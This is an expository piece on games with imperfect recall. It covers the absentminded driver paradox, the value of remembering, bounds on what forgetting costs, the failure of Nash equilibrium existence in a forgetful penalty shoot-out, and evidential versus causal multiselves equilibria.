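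The ratio also changes when the same amount is added to every payoff, even though the player's best strategy stays the same. Berker and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative, but this doesn't prevent the change. If every outcome is worth 1 more to the driver, the value of recall falls from 3 to 5 ÷ (7/3), or about 2.14. In the forgetful poker game, the best state-based strategy earns zero on average, so the ratio is undefined. If we add $2 to every outcome to make the payoffs non-negative, the value of recall is (7/3) ÷ 2 = 7/6.

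A lone player's value of recall is never below 1, because she can always ignore what she remembers (with other players in the game, recall can hurt her). Berker and colleagues prove that only absentmindedness and chance moves can raise the value above 1. In a game with neither, she can choose the ending she likes best and plan to take the action that leads towards it at each state on the way. These instructions never conflict, because she visits each state at most once, and no chance move can divert her. She therefore gets the highest payoff in the game with or without perfect recall.

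### How much absentmindedness can cost

Suppose first that there are no chance moves. Take an ending z, and suppose that the path to it passes through information state I a total of n(I) times and takes action a there n(a) times. If the player wants to reach z as often as possible, she should choose each action as often as the path requires it, with probability n(a)/n(I). She then reaches z with probability

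α(z) = the product of (n(a)/n(I))ⁿ⁽ᵃ⁾ over all actions a on the path at states visited more than once.

Berker and colleagues call α(z) the absentmindedness coefficient of z. By aiming for z, the player earns at least α(z) times its payoff u(z). With perfect recall she would simply go to the best ending, z\*. It follows that

value of recall ≤ u(z\*) ÷ (the largest α(z)u(z)) ≤ 1/α(z\*).

The driver's path home passes through the junction state twice, continuing once and exiting once. Its coefficient is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the value of recall is at most 4. The true value is 3, lower than the bound because the bound counts only the payoff from getting home, and a driver who aims for home sometimes gets the motel's payoff instead. On the three-exit highway, the coefficient is (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27, which gives a bound of 6.75, while the true value is about 5.47.

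In some games the bound is exact. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a player chooses left or right in each of n rounds, where n is even. He earns 1 if he goes left in the first n/2 rounds and right in the rest. Any mistake ends the game with nothing, and he loses his memory after every choice. He therefore has only one information state, and every deterministic plan earns 0. If he goes left with probability p, he succeeds with probability

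pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ² = (p(1 − p))ⁿᐟ².

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals 2⁻ⁿ. With perfect recall he would earn 1, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ, which equals the bound. In a game with ten rounds, tossing a fair coin wins him the game one time in 1,024 on average.

The loss depends more on how evenly the required path divides between the actions than on the number of visits. If the driver lives at the seventeenth exit, his best strategy is to exit with probability 1/17 at each junction, which gets him home about one time in 45. The left-right game with sixteen rounds involves one choice fewer, but the player succeeds only one time in 65,536. Berker and colleagues show that a state with k available actions, visited n times, contributes at most a factor of kⁿ to the bound 1/α(z), or nⁿ if n is smaller than k. The loss is largest when the player has to take every action equally often.

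### How much forgetting a chance move can cost

Even without absentmindedness, a player can lose by forgetting the outcome of a chance move. For example, she may see a card but have forgotten it by the time she needs to act on it.

Berker and colleagues bound this loss with two quantities. The chance coefficient χ(z) of an ending is the product of the probabilities of the chance moves on the way to it. The branching factor β(h) of a chance move h limits how many different endings can follow it when the player uses a pure strategy. To calculate it, count 1 for each outcome of h that has no further chance moves after it. For every other outcome, add the largest branching factor among the chance moves that can come later. If chance has three outcomes, for example, and one of them leads to a coin toss, the branching factor is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. In games without absentmindedness,

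value of recall ≤ (best payoff with perfect recall) ÷ (the largest χ(z)u(z)) ≤ the largest β(h).

The proof starts from Isbell's result that a player with perfect recall has an optimal pure strategy. This strategy leads to at most β endings, where β is the largest branching factor in the game, and its expected payoff is the sum of χ(z)u(z) over these endings. The largest term is therefore at least 1/β of the total. A player who forgets can still aim for the ending with the largest term and ignore the others, so she gets at least 1/β of the payoff she would get with perfect recall.

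This bound can be exact too. Suppose chance picks one of n symbols with equal probability and shows it to the player, who has to name it twice and earns 1 if she is right both times. She can see the symbol when she first names it, but by the second time she has forgotten both the symbol and her first answer. Any second guess is right with probability 1/n, so her expected payoff is at most 1/n, and randomising between guesses doesn't raise it. With perfect recall she would earn 1, so the value of recall is n, which is also the branching factor.

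For the forgetful poker game, the bound is much too high. There are six possible deals, so the branching factor is 6. With $2 added to every outcome, the best ending pays $4 and has probability 1/6, which gives a tighter bound of 7/3 ÷ 4/6 = 3.5. The true value is 7/6. The bound allows for the case where the forgetful player does well after one deal and gets nothing after the others, but in this game a single plan does reasonably well after several deals.

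Berker and colleagues prove that when a game has both absentmindedness and chance moves, the two bounds multiply, so the value of recall is at most the largest β(h) divided by the smallest α(z).

### What a clock gives back

A clock that numbers the player's decisions removes the first kind of loss. Two visits to the same state in one play get different numbers, so a player who sees both the state and the number is never in the same situation twice. The driver continues at decision 1, exits at decision 2 and gets 4. The player in the left-right game goes left until decision n/2 and right after that, and earns 1.

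The same is true of clocks that measure ordinary time. Jakobsen and colleagues require each move to happen at least one unit of time after the previous one, so two points on the same path can never have the same time. Every schedule for a game with absentmindedness therefore reveals some information.

A lone player with a clock also has no reason to randomise. Cristau and colleagues note that she can make all her random draws before the start. Like the driver who tosses his coin in the bar, she therefore does no better than with her best deterministic plan.

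But a clock cannot restore a forgotten observation. In the symbol game, as in forgetful poker, the player already knows which decision she is making, so the clock doesn't help and she still earns 1/n. Fox and colleagues draw the same distinction between a "forgetful" player, who has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, and an "absent-minded" one, who doesn't know whether she has made the decision.

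Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which play never ends. In effect, the player is in one of two rooms that look the same, and she has two actions, A and B. In the first room, B earns her R and moves her to the other room, while A loses her R and leaves her where she is. In the second room, the actions swap roles. If she always takes the same action, she soon gets stuck in the room where it loses. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, she breaks even on average. If she alternates between A and B, she may lose R at the first stage, but she earns R at every stage after that. The differences in payoff between these strategies grow without limit as R increases.

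Suppose R is 1, payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per stage, and the player is equally likely to start in either room. Always taking the same action then gives an expected total of −9, the fair coin gives 0, and alternating gives 9. A player who could see the rooms would get 10. Perfect recall gives no more than the clock here, because the player never knew which room she started in.

The best payoffs in all these games are as follows.

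| Game | State-based, deterministic | State-based, randomised | With a clock | With the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, two exits | 1 | 4/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Driver, three exits | 1 | 1.83 | 10 | 10 |
| Left-right game, n rounds | 0 | 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical rooms | −9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Naming a symbol twice | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Forgetful poker (in dollars) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

A player can suffer both losses in the same game. Suppose the second exit is open half the time, and the driver hears on the radio in the bar whether it is open. Taking it leads home and is worth 4 if it is open, but is worth 0 if it is closed. By the time he reaches the highway he has forgotten the report, and he still can't tell the junctions apart. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is 2p(1 − p) + p² = 2p − p². This is largest at p = 1, so he should always continue and get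 1. Randomising doesn't help, because taking the second exit is now worth only 2 on average.

With a clock he can take the second exit every time and get 2. If he also remembers the report, he can average 2.5 by taking the exit when it is open and driving on to the motel when it is closed. The value of recall is therefore 2.5, well below the combined bound of 2 ÷ ¼ = 8. The clock contributes a factor of 2 and remembering the report a factor of 1.25.

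## Does a finite game still have an equilibrium?

A forgetful player with no opponent, or with an opponent whose strategy is fixed, always has a best strategy, because her expected payoff varies continuously with her action probabilities and so reaches a maximum. When the opponent can respond, each player's best strategy depends on the other's, so an equilibrium requires strategies that are best against each other. Nash proved that a finite game always has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. If they must use behaviour strategies and one of them forgets, there may be none, even in a game with only three decisions.

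### The step that fails in Nash's proof

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, needed only about a page. Take any combination of strategies, one per player, and collect all the combinations in which each player replies as well as possible to what the others do in the first one. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own collection of best replies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the set of strategies is closed, bounded and convex, and three conditions hold:

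- Every combination has at least one best reply.
- Any weighted average of two best replies to the same combination is also a best reply, so the best replies form a convex set.
- If a sequence of combinations and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the combinations.

The first and third conditions follow from the continuity of the payoffs. The second holds for mixed strategies because a player's expected payoff is linear in the weights she puts on her pure strategies. If two mixed strategies each earn 5 and no strategy earns more, choosing between them at random also earns 5. Under perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem then turns the equilibrium into one in behaviour strategies.

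Without perfect recall, that conversion is not available, so the argument has to work directly for behaviour strategies. Their payoffs are still continuous, so the first and third conditions still hold, but the second can fail. To average two behaviour strategies, a player averages their probabilities at each information state rather than choosing one of the two strategies at random. For example, a player using the average of "left twice" and "right twice" tosses a fair coin at each decision, so the two choices differ half the time. If differing choices give a low payoff, the average of two best replies can be a bad reply.

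### A forgetful penalty shoot-out

Wichardt (2008) gave a counterexample of this kind in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retold it as a penalty shoot-out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. The version here keeps their story but uses simpler payoffs.

A shooter picks left or right before the whistle. Just before she kicks, she picks again, having forgotten her first choice. If the two choices differ, she misses. If they match, the ball goes to that side, and she scores unless the keeper dives the same way. He dives without knowing her choices. A goal is worth 1 to her and −1 to him, and anything else is worth 0 to both, so the game is zero-sum.

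Let a and b be the probabilities that the shooter picks left at her first and second decisions, and let q be the probability that the keeper dives left. Her expected payoff is

ab(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − b)q.

If the keeper always dives right, she scores with probability ab, and if he always dives left, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so she can guarantee only the smaller of the two. Their product is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. She can guarantee ¼ by tossing a fair coin at each decision.

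The keeper can hold her to ½ by diving each way half the time, since she then scores on at most half of her shots. He can't do better, because whatever q he chooses, she can shoot left twice and score with probability 1 − q, or right twice and score with probability q, and one of these is at least ½.

These two values rule out an equilibrium. In an equilibrium the shooter would reply optimally to the keeper, so her payoff would be at least ½. But the keeper would also reply optimally to her, so her payoff would be at most ¼.

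If the keeper dives right more often than left, the shooter's only best reply is to go left twice. He should then always dive left, so she should switch to going right twice, and so on. If he dives each way half the time, her only best replies are "left twice" and "right twice", each worth ½. Against either one, he would want to dive to one side every time. Averaging her two best replies gives a strategy of flipping a fair coin at each decision, which earns only ¼. This is the gap in the set of best replies that stops Nash's proof from working.

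Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the two guaranteed values are equal. If they are equal, the strategies that guarantee them form an equilibrium, and the converse follows from the argument just given. The proof works for any class of strategies. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen report in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that Kuhn showed the values are always equal for behaviour strategies under perfect recall.

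The difference between the values also limits how close the players can get to an equilibrium. For any pair of strategies in the shoot-out, the shooter's possible gain from switching to her best reply and the keeper's from switching to his add up to at least ½ − ¼ = ¼, so at least one of them can always gain 1/8 or more.

A lone player who forgets her first choice can plan to make the same choice twice. The shooter can do this too, but the keeper will learn to expect it. She has to randomize so that he can't predict her choice, but still make the same choice both times, and she can't guarantee that if she draws independently each time.

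### How costly does a mismatch have to be?

In Wichardt's original game a mismatch is much worse. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) gives its payoff formula. When the first player's choices agree, she gets 1 or −1, depending on what the opponent does, and when they disagree, she gets −5. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 2 puts them on the shoot-out's scale, where a goal is worth 1 and a save 0. A mismatch is then worth −2.

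More generally, let m be the shooter's payoff from a mismatch. If m is positive, we can think of a mismatch as a weak shot that goes in with probability m whichever way the keeper dives. If she flips a fair coin at each decision, she chooses left twice with probability ¼, right twice with probability ¼, and a mismatch with probability ½. She therefore gets ¼ + m/2 against either dive, which is the most she can guarantee when m is between −½ and ½. For lower values of m, she does best to pick a side without randomising, which guarantees 0.

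| Payoff from a mismatch | Shooter can guarantee | Keeper can hold her to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (Wichardt's game, rescaled) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 (the shoot-out above) | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| ¼ | 3/8 | ½ | 1/8 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| ¾ | ¾ | ¾ | 0 |

An equilibrium exists when m is at least ½. There is a gap for every smaller m, so the failure of equilibrium to exist does not depend on a particular choice of payoffs. The gap is ½ when m is at most −½ and shrinks steadily as m rises from −½ to ½.

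### The coin toss as hidden memory

Now suppose the shooter tosses one fair coin before the whistle. On heads she goes left twice, and on tails she goes right twice. She scores with probability ½ whichever way the keeper dives, and if he dives each way half the time, she can't do better. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium with value ½. The coin toss is a mixed strategy, and Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

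But to carry out this plan, she has to consult the result of the toss at her second decision, and she can infer from it which side she picked at her first. Under the rules, she has forgotten this. Tewolde and colleagues leave such mixed strategies out of their analysis because they imply "a form of memory".

To measure how much this memory is worth, suppose she picks each side equally often and her two choices agree with probability r. She then scores with probability r/2 whichever way the keeper dives. Independent coin tosses give r = ½ and a payoff of ¼, while a single remembered toss gives r = 1 and a payoff of ½. If she tossed one coin but remembered the result correctly eight times out of ten, she would score with probability 0.4.

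Whether the shooter should be allowed to use the coin depends on why she forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a forgetful player as a team whose members share the same payoffs but can't communicate during play. The team uses a mixed strategy if it coordinates its random choices before the game, and a behaviour strategy if each member randomises alone. A mixed strategy is realistic if two teammates make the shooter's two decisions, because they can agree on a coin toss in the changing room. It is unrealistic for a single player whose memory is wiped between the decisions, because she would forget how the coin landed along with her first choice.

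Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where no player can gain by switching to another mixed strategy. With absentmindedness, however, a player may still gain by switching to a behaviour strategy, because some behaviour strategies have no equivalent mixed strategy. For the lone driver with two exits, always continuing is an equilibrium in mixed strategies and earns 1, but he could get 4/3 by randomising at each junction.

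### When a clock restores the equilibrium

A clock would not help the shooter, because she always knows whether she is making her first or second choice. That is why her strategy has separate probabilities a and b. Carminati and colleagues study only games like this one, in which players always know how many moves have taken place but may forget what they did or saw.

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) describes a game that has no equilibrium and in which a clock does help. The paper also mentions that Başar and Olsder noted informally in 1999 that an equilibrium may not exist. In the game, the absentminded driver is fleeing a policeman, who can wait either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. The second exit has a camera, so she is always caught if she leaves there. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he loses 1. Otherwise, both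 get 0.

If she continues with probability p at each junction, and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her expected payoff is

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This payoff curve bends upwards for any positive q, unlike the lone driver's, which peaks in the middle. Every intermediate p therefore earns less than the better of always exiting and always continuing. If q is zero, she should always exit. She therefore never randomises in an equilibrium. But if she doesn't randomise, the policeman can wait in the right place and catch her every time, and she would then want to change her plan.

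For a given p, she can guarantee only the smaller of p² and 1 − p. This guarantee is largest at p ≈ 0.618, where the two are equal and she escapes with probability 0.382. The policeman can keep that probability to at most ½ by choosing his position with a fair coin.

With a clock, she can toss a coin at the first junction and always continue at the second. She then escapes half the time wherever the policeman waits, and the game has an equilibrium. The clock gives her perfect recall here because she can reach the second junction only by continuing at the first. The shooter can reach her second decision after either choice, so she can't infer her first choice from knowing that she is at her second decision.

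A game without an equilibrium can also be part of a larger game that has one. Lambert and colleagues let the driver surrender before the chase, which gives both players 0. If she flees instead, the policeman can intercept her car and cause an accident, in which each of them loses 1. In one equilibrium she surrenders because he is prepared to intercept her. This threat isn't credible, since he could let her onto the highway and toss a coin to choose his position, losing no more than ½ on average. The strategies form an equilibrium only because play never reaches the chase, for which the players have no equilibrium strategies.

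### Forgetting only one's own actions

Kaneko and Kline identified A-loss recall as the kind of forgetting that a mixed strategy can fully make up for. A player has A-loss recall if everything she forgets results from forgetting her own actions. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, define it as a condition on any two histories in the same information state. Either she took the same sequence of actions in both, or both passed through an earlier information state at which she took different actions in the two histories.

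The shooter has A-loss recall because the two histories at her second decision differ in what she did at her first. The forgetful player in Wichardt's original game has it too. The forgetful poker player does not, because when she has checked and faces a bet, she may have held the Jack or the King, and these histories separated at the deal, before she acted. The absentminded driver also lacks A-loss recall. He has taken no action before the first junction and has continued once before the second, so there is no earlier state at which he acted in two different ways.

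Kaneko and Kline (1995) prove in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall* that mixed strategies fully make up for missing recall if and only if the player has A-loss recall. A player who follows a deterministic plan can look up her own earlier actions in it. For example, a shooter who has planned to go left twice knows at her second decision that she went left at her first. In effect, she has the same deterministic plans as a player who forgets nothing, and therefore the same mixed strategies. A poker player who forgets her card can't look it up in her plan, because the dealer chose it, so no mixed strategy lets her check with all three cards and then fold only the Jack. Behaviour strategies never fully make up for missing recall, even when the player has A-loss recall.

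A-loss recall also matters for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that, in games with no chance moves, a pure equilibrium exists for every assignment of payoffs only if the game has A-loss recall. For example, suppose an opponent picks a side, and the player sees it and presses one of two buttons. She then forgets both what she saw and which button she pressed, and has to name the side. She wins if she names it correctly, and he wins otherwise. This game has no pure equilibrium, whereas if she remembered the side, she would name it and win. A-loss recall is not sufficient, since a guessing game in which each player moves once has no pure equilibrium even though nobody forgets anything.

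### A test for when an equilibrium exists

Čermák and colleagues prove when a two-player game with A-loss recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. They compare it with the same game in which players keep their whole records, so that each merged information state splits into several. The original game has an equilibrium if and only if the game with full records has one in which each player acts the same way within each group of states that forgetting would merge.

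One direction is straightforward. If the restored game has such an equilibrium, the players can also use it in the forgetful game, because it doesn't depend on anything they have forgotten. Every deterministic deviation in the forgetful game is also possible in the restored game, where it doesn't increase the deviating player's payoff. Checking deterministic deviations is enough because no play visits a state twice.

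In the other direction, any equilibrium of the forgetful game is also an equilibrium of the restored game under A-loss recall, because every deterministic plan in the restored game is, in effect, already available in the forgetful game. Since no player can gain by deviating in the forgetful game, none can gain by deviating in the restored game.

In the restored shoot-out, the second decision splits into two states, "after left" and "after right". The shooter's only equilibrium strategy is to pick each side half the time at first and then repeat her choice, so she goes left with probability 1 after left and probability 0 after right. Forgetting merges these two states, so the forgetful game fails the test. If a mismatch is worth ½, the restored game has further equilibria. In one of them she tosses a fair coin at every decision, whatever she did before, so the forgetful game passes the test.

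The restored game often has many equilibria, and only one of them needs to pass. In an example from Čermák and colleagues, the only equilibria that pass are blends of others, so a search that checks only unblended equilibria would miss them. Deciding whether any equilibrium exists is computationally hard even for games with A-loss recall.

Outside this class, passing the test still guarantees an equilibrium, but a game that fails may have one too. For example, suppose the forgetful poker player faces an opponent who follows a fixed, crude rule. We can treat his moves as chance moves, so any best strategy for her is an equilibrium, and one exists. But with her memory restored, her best strategy is to fold the Jack and call with the Queen and the King. This treats the merged states differently, so the game fails the test. The second half of the proof does not work here because the restored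 game gives her deterministic plans that she did not have before.

### Conditions on the payoffs

Other conditions restrict the payoffs as well as what players forget. Čermák and colleagues describe earlier work on "well-formed" games, in which players may forget only details that make little difference. Two merged decision points must have similar histories, and the endings that can follow one must pair up with the endings that can follow the other so that paired payoffs differ by no more than a fixed bound. Standard algorithms designed for perfect recall can then still find an approximate equilibrium. The shoot-out falls far short of this condition, because the same second choice can lead to a goal after one first choice and a miss after the other.

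Leon and colleagues use Rosen's condition, which guarantees an equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, whatever the others do. Concavity means that the average of two strategies earns at least the average of their payoffs. The average of two best replies is then also a best reply, as Nash's proof requires.

The lone driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², satisfies this condition, since its second derivative is −6 everywhere. In larger games the payoffs are polynomials in many probabilities, and concavity is harder to check. Leon and colleagues try to write the downward curvature in terms of sums of squares, which can never be negative. If they succeed, this proves that an equilibrium exists.

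Without absentmindedness, the condition is very restrictive. Each probability then appears in the payoff only to the first power, so any curvature comes from products of different probabilities, such as ab. This product bends upwards if the player raises a and b together, and downwards if she raises one and lowers the other. The payoff is therefore concave only if all such products cancel. In Wichardt's game the product has coefficient 10. Leon and colleagues had to remove this term entirely to reach the nearest zero-sum game that has the same information structure and meets a slightly stronger version of the condition.

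In the rescaled shoot-out, the coefficient of ab is 1 − 2m, where m is the value of a mismatch. The equilibrium first appears at m = ½, where this coefficient is zero. For larger m the coefficient is negative and the payoff is no longer concave, but there is still an equilibrium. For example, if m = ¾, the shooter deliberately picks left and then right, the keeper dives each way half the time, and neither can gain by changing.

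## What can replace an equilibrium when none exists?

When a game with forgetful players has no Nash equilibrium, we can still look for strategies that pass a weaker test, in which a player may change only one decision at a time instead of her whole strategy. If a player is absentminded, the meaning of "one decision" is unclear, because she may make the same decision several times. The main answers come from a dispute about the absentminded driver, a problem with only one player.

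### The driver changes his mind

In the bar, the driver works out that his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction, which earns 4/3 on average. He then reaches a junction, as he knew he would, and can ask how likely it is to be the first one. In 300 trips with this plan, he would see the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times. Piccione and Rubinstein base his belief on these long-run frequencies, so he thinks he is at the first junction with probability 0.6.

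Suppose he now picks a new probability p of continuing, for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first junction, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Overall, he expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

His original plan, p = 2/3, gives 1.6. The maximum is 1.8, at p = 1/3, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. But if he used p = 1/3 on every trip, he would earn only 1 on average, the same as if he always drove to the motel.

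Piccione and Rubinstein see the driver's case as a conflict between two principles of rationality that are consistent under perfect recall. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan has no reason to revise it unless her information or preferences change. The second is that she should always maximise her expected payoff given her current beliefs.

A plan is time consistent if the player never wants to replace it at any information state she reaches. The driver's only time-consistent plan is to exit with probability 5/9. Under this plan, he believes he is at the first junction with probability 9/13, and when he recalculates he gets 5/9 again. But the plan earns only 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than his best plan earns, so his best plan is not time consistent.

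### Changing only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agreed that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but denied that this leads to an inconsistency. In their view, he controls only his choice at the junction where he is. He has either already made his choice at the other junction or will make it when he gets there. The calculation above goes wrong by letting him change both choices at once.

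We can check this by holding his probability of continuing at the other junction at 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he reaches the second, where his plan is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. He therefore expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 from continuing. Both actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

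This is not a coincidence. If his plan is to continue with probability p, continuing on a single visit is worth

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

more than exiting. The numerator is the slope of his payoff curve in the bar, which is zero at the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in general that an optimal strategy always passes this one-visit test, which they call "modified multiself consistency". *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, likewise describes the agreement between planning and acting as a general phenomenon.

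### Objections to both sides

The two junctions look identical to the driver, so he reasons the same way at both. If he finds a good reason to exit now, he should expect to find it at the other junction too. Aumann and colleagues accept this, but they still treat his choice at the other junction as fixed. They called the idea that he controls both choices a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, responded by asking what mysterious process would convince the driver that a change of mind was a single event.

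The one-visit reply also works only if the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is always to continue, which gives a payoff of 1. At a junction, he then thinks each position equally likely, so exiting on this visit alone has an expected payoff of ½ × 4 = 2. He therefore wants to exit, even though he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed. If he then realises that he would have exited at the first junction too, he must conclude that he is at the first junction, so he wants to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein consider the paradox strongest in this version.

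Whether a player controls her later choices can also depend on details that the game tree leaves out. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who follows a computer program. At a junction, he can replace the program with another that continues with a different probability from then on, so his present choice changes what happens later. Suppose the current program continues with probability 2/3, the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and he believes he refused any earlier chance to switch. Switching is then worth 1.8 and refusing is worth 1.6. The only program that he would never want to replace exits with probability 5/9.

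The forgetful poker player raises a similar question about whether she can give her later self an order. One of her best plans is to call every bet at her second decision, but when she sees that she has the Jack, she would rather check now and fold later. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them to fire. Similarly, the poker player might forget her card but remember the word "fold", and she would then recover the full third of a dollar per hand that forgetting costs her.

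There are objections to the driver's re-optimisation as well. It keeps his belief at 0.6 while he considers other plans, although this belief came from continuing with probability 2/3. If the belief changes with p, his expected payoff becomes

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is largest at p ≈ 0.53. This still differs from 2/3. The numerator is twice his payoff in the bar, because every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two junctions and so counts twice in this average. A trip that ends at the first exit counts once. For the same reason, he values his original plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Grove and Halpern with the observation that he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop driving, although in the bar he would consider it fair.

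The driver could instead count each trip once. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects this choice to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and her memory of any first waking is erased. "Thirders" count wakings and give heads a probability of 1/3, while "halfers" count tosses and give it 1/2. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. For a halfer, seeing a junction gives no evidence about where the trip will end, since every trip passes one. Each plan therefore has the same expected payoff on the road as in the bar, and continuing with probability 2/3 remains the best plan.

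But the halfer's belief fails the one-visit test. Under the original plan, he thinks he is at the first junction with probability 2/3, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, while exiting is worth 4/3. He can also lose money on bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he takes a road with one junction or one with two, and he always continues. At every junction, someone offers him a bet in which he wins $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses $1 if he is on the long one. He accepts because he thinks the roads are equally likely. Since he makes the bet twice on the long road, he loses an average of 45 cents per trip.

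The driver therefore keeps his original plan if he counts visits and considers changing one choice, or if he counts trips and considers changing the whole plan. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, are among the few who argue against keeping it, defending a different probability in one version of the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein regard the plan made in the bar as the right rule for a driver who can commit to it, but say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

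### Each information state as a separate agent

The multiselves approach generalizes these ideas by treating a player as a team of agents, one for each information state. The agents share the player's payoffs but choose independently, and each takes the others' strategies as given. If the player is absentminded, an agent who reconsiders could be changing her choice at every visit to her state or at only one. Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for each case and name each after a different theory of rational choice.

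Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player judges an action by the payoff she should expect on learning that she has chosen it. If the driver exits now, that is evidence that he exits at the other junction too. A set of strategies is an EDT equilibrium if no player can raise her expected payoff by changing her lottery for every visit to a single information state while all other choices stay fixed.

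Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what it brings about. A set of strategies is a CDT equilibrium if no player can gain by changing her action on a single visit, while she follows her old strategy on all other visits. To check this, take an information state I and an action a, and compute

C(a) = the sum over all histories h in I of P(h) × U(h, a).

Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h, and U(h, a) is her expected payoff if she takes a at h and everyone follows the original strategies afterwards. In a CDT equilibrium, she gives positive probability only to actions with the largest C(a). For the driver's plan of 2/3, exiting gives 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, and continuing gives 1 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3. Dividing 8/3 by 5/3, the average number of junctions per trip, gives the 1.6 found earlier.

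In both definitions, Tewolde and colleagues measure gains by the expected payoff before play starts. The driver's EDT equilibrium is therefore the best plan he could have made in the bar, and the re-optimised plan of 1/3 is not an EDT equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, because a player who can't gain by any change of strategy can't gain by changing the lottery at a single information state.

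Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. Suppose some strategies are not a CDT equilibrium because a player could gain by switching to action a on a single visit to an information state. She could then raise the probability of a by a small amount ε at all visits to that state. This changes her payoff by ε times the combined one-visit gain, plus terms of order ε² and higher from changing several visits at once. For small enough ε the first term dominates, so she gains, and the original strategies are not an EDT equilibrium.

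Neither statement holds in reverse. An EDT equilibrium may not be the best strategy. Suppose a player picks left or right twice and forgets her first pick. She earns 1 for left twice, 2 for right twice and 0 for a mismatch. "Left twice" is an EDT equilibrium because changing either pick alone produces a mismatch, but "right twice" earns more. A CDT equilibrium also may not be an EDT equilibrium. On the highway where only the third exit leads home, a driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and still get 0, so always exiting is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, since tossing a fair coin at every exit would sometimes get him home.

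Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide, because no play of the game reaches the same information state twice. When each player has only one information state, EDT and Nash equilibria coincide.

### A solution that always exists

A game with several players may have no EDT equilibrium. In the chase between the driver and the policeman, each player has only one information state, so an EDT equilibrium would be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues give another example, a penalty shoot-out with an absentminded shooter.

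Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium, which they call a "multiselves agent equilibrium". Their proof builds on Itzhak Gilboa's suggestion to replace the driver with two agents. Chance decides which agent acts at the first junction, and neither learns the result. Each agent acts at most once, so its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it chooses. The average of two best replies is therefore also a best reply. This is the step in Nash's proof that fails for forgetful players.

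In one equilibrium of the two-agent game, one agent always exits and the other always continues, so they get home half the time and earn 2 on average. The real driver cannot use this equilibrium because he would have to act differently at two junctions he can't tell apart. Lambert and colleagues therefore look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all agents who stand for the same information state use the same lottery. They adapt a step from Nash's later work that moves each agent's strategy towards better replies. This step keeps symmetric strategies symmetric, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a symmetric equilibrium exists. An agent can gain in the new game exactly when the original player could gain by changing what he does on one visit, so the symmetric equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium of the original game.

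In the chase, the driver continues with probability 0.618, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. The driver's plan is also the one that guarantees her the most. With these probabilities, the policeman is indifferent between his two positions, and the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting on any single visit.

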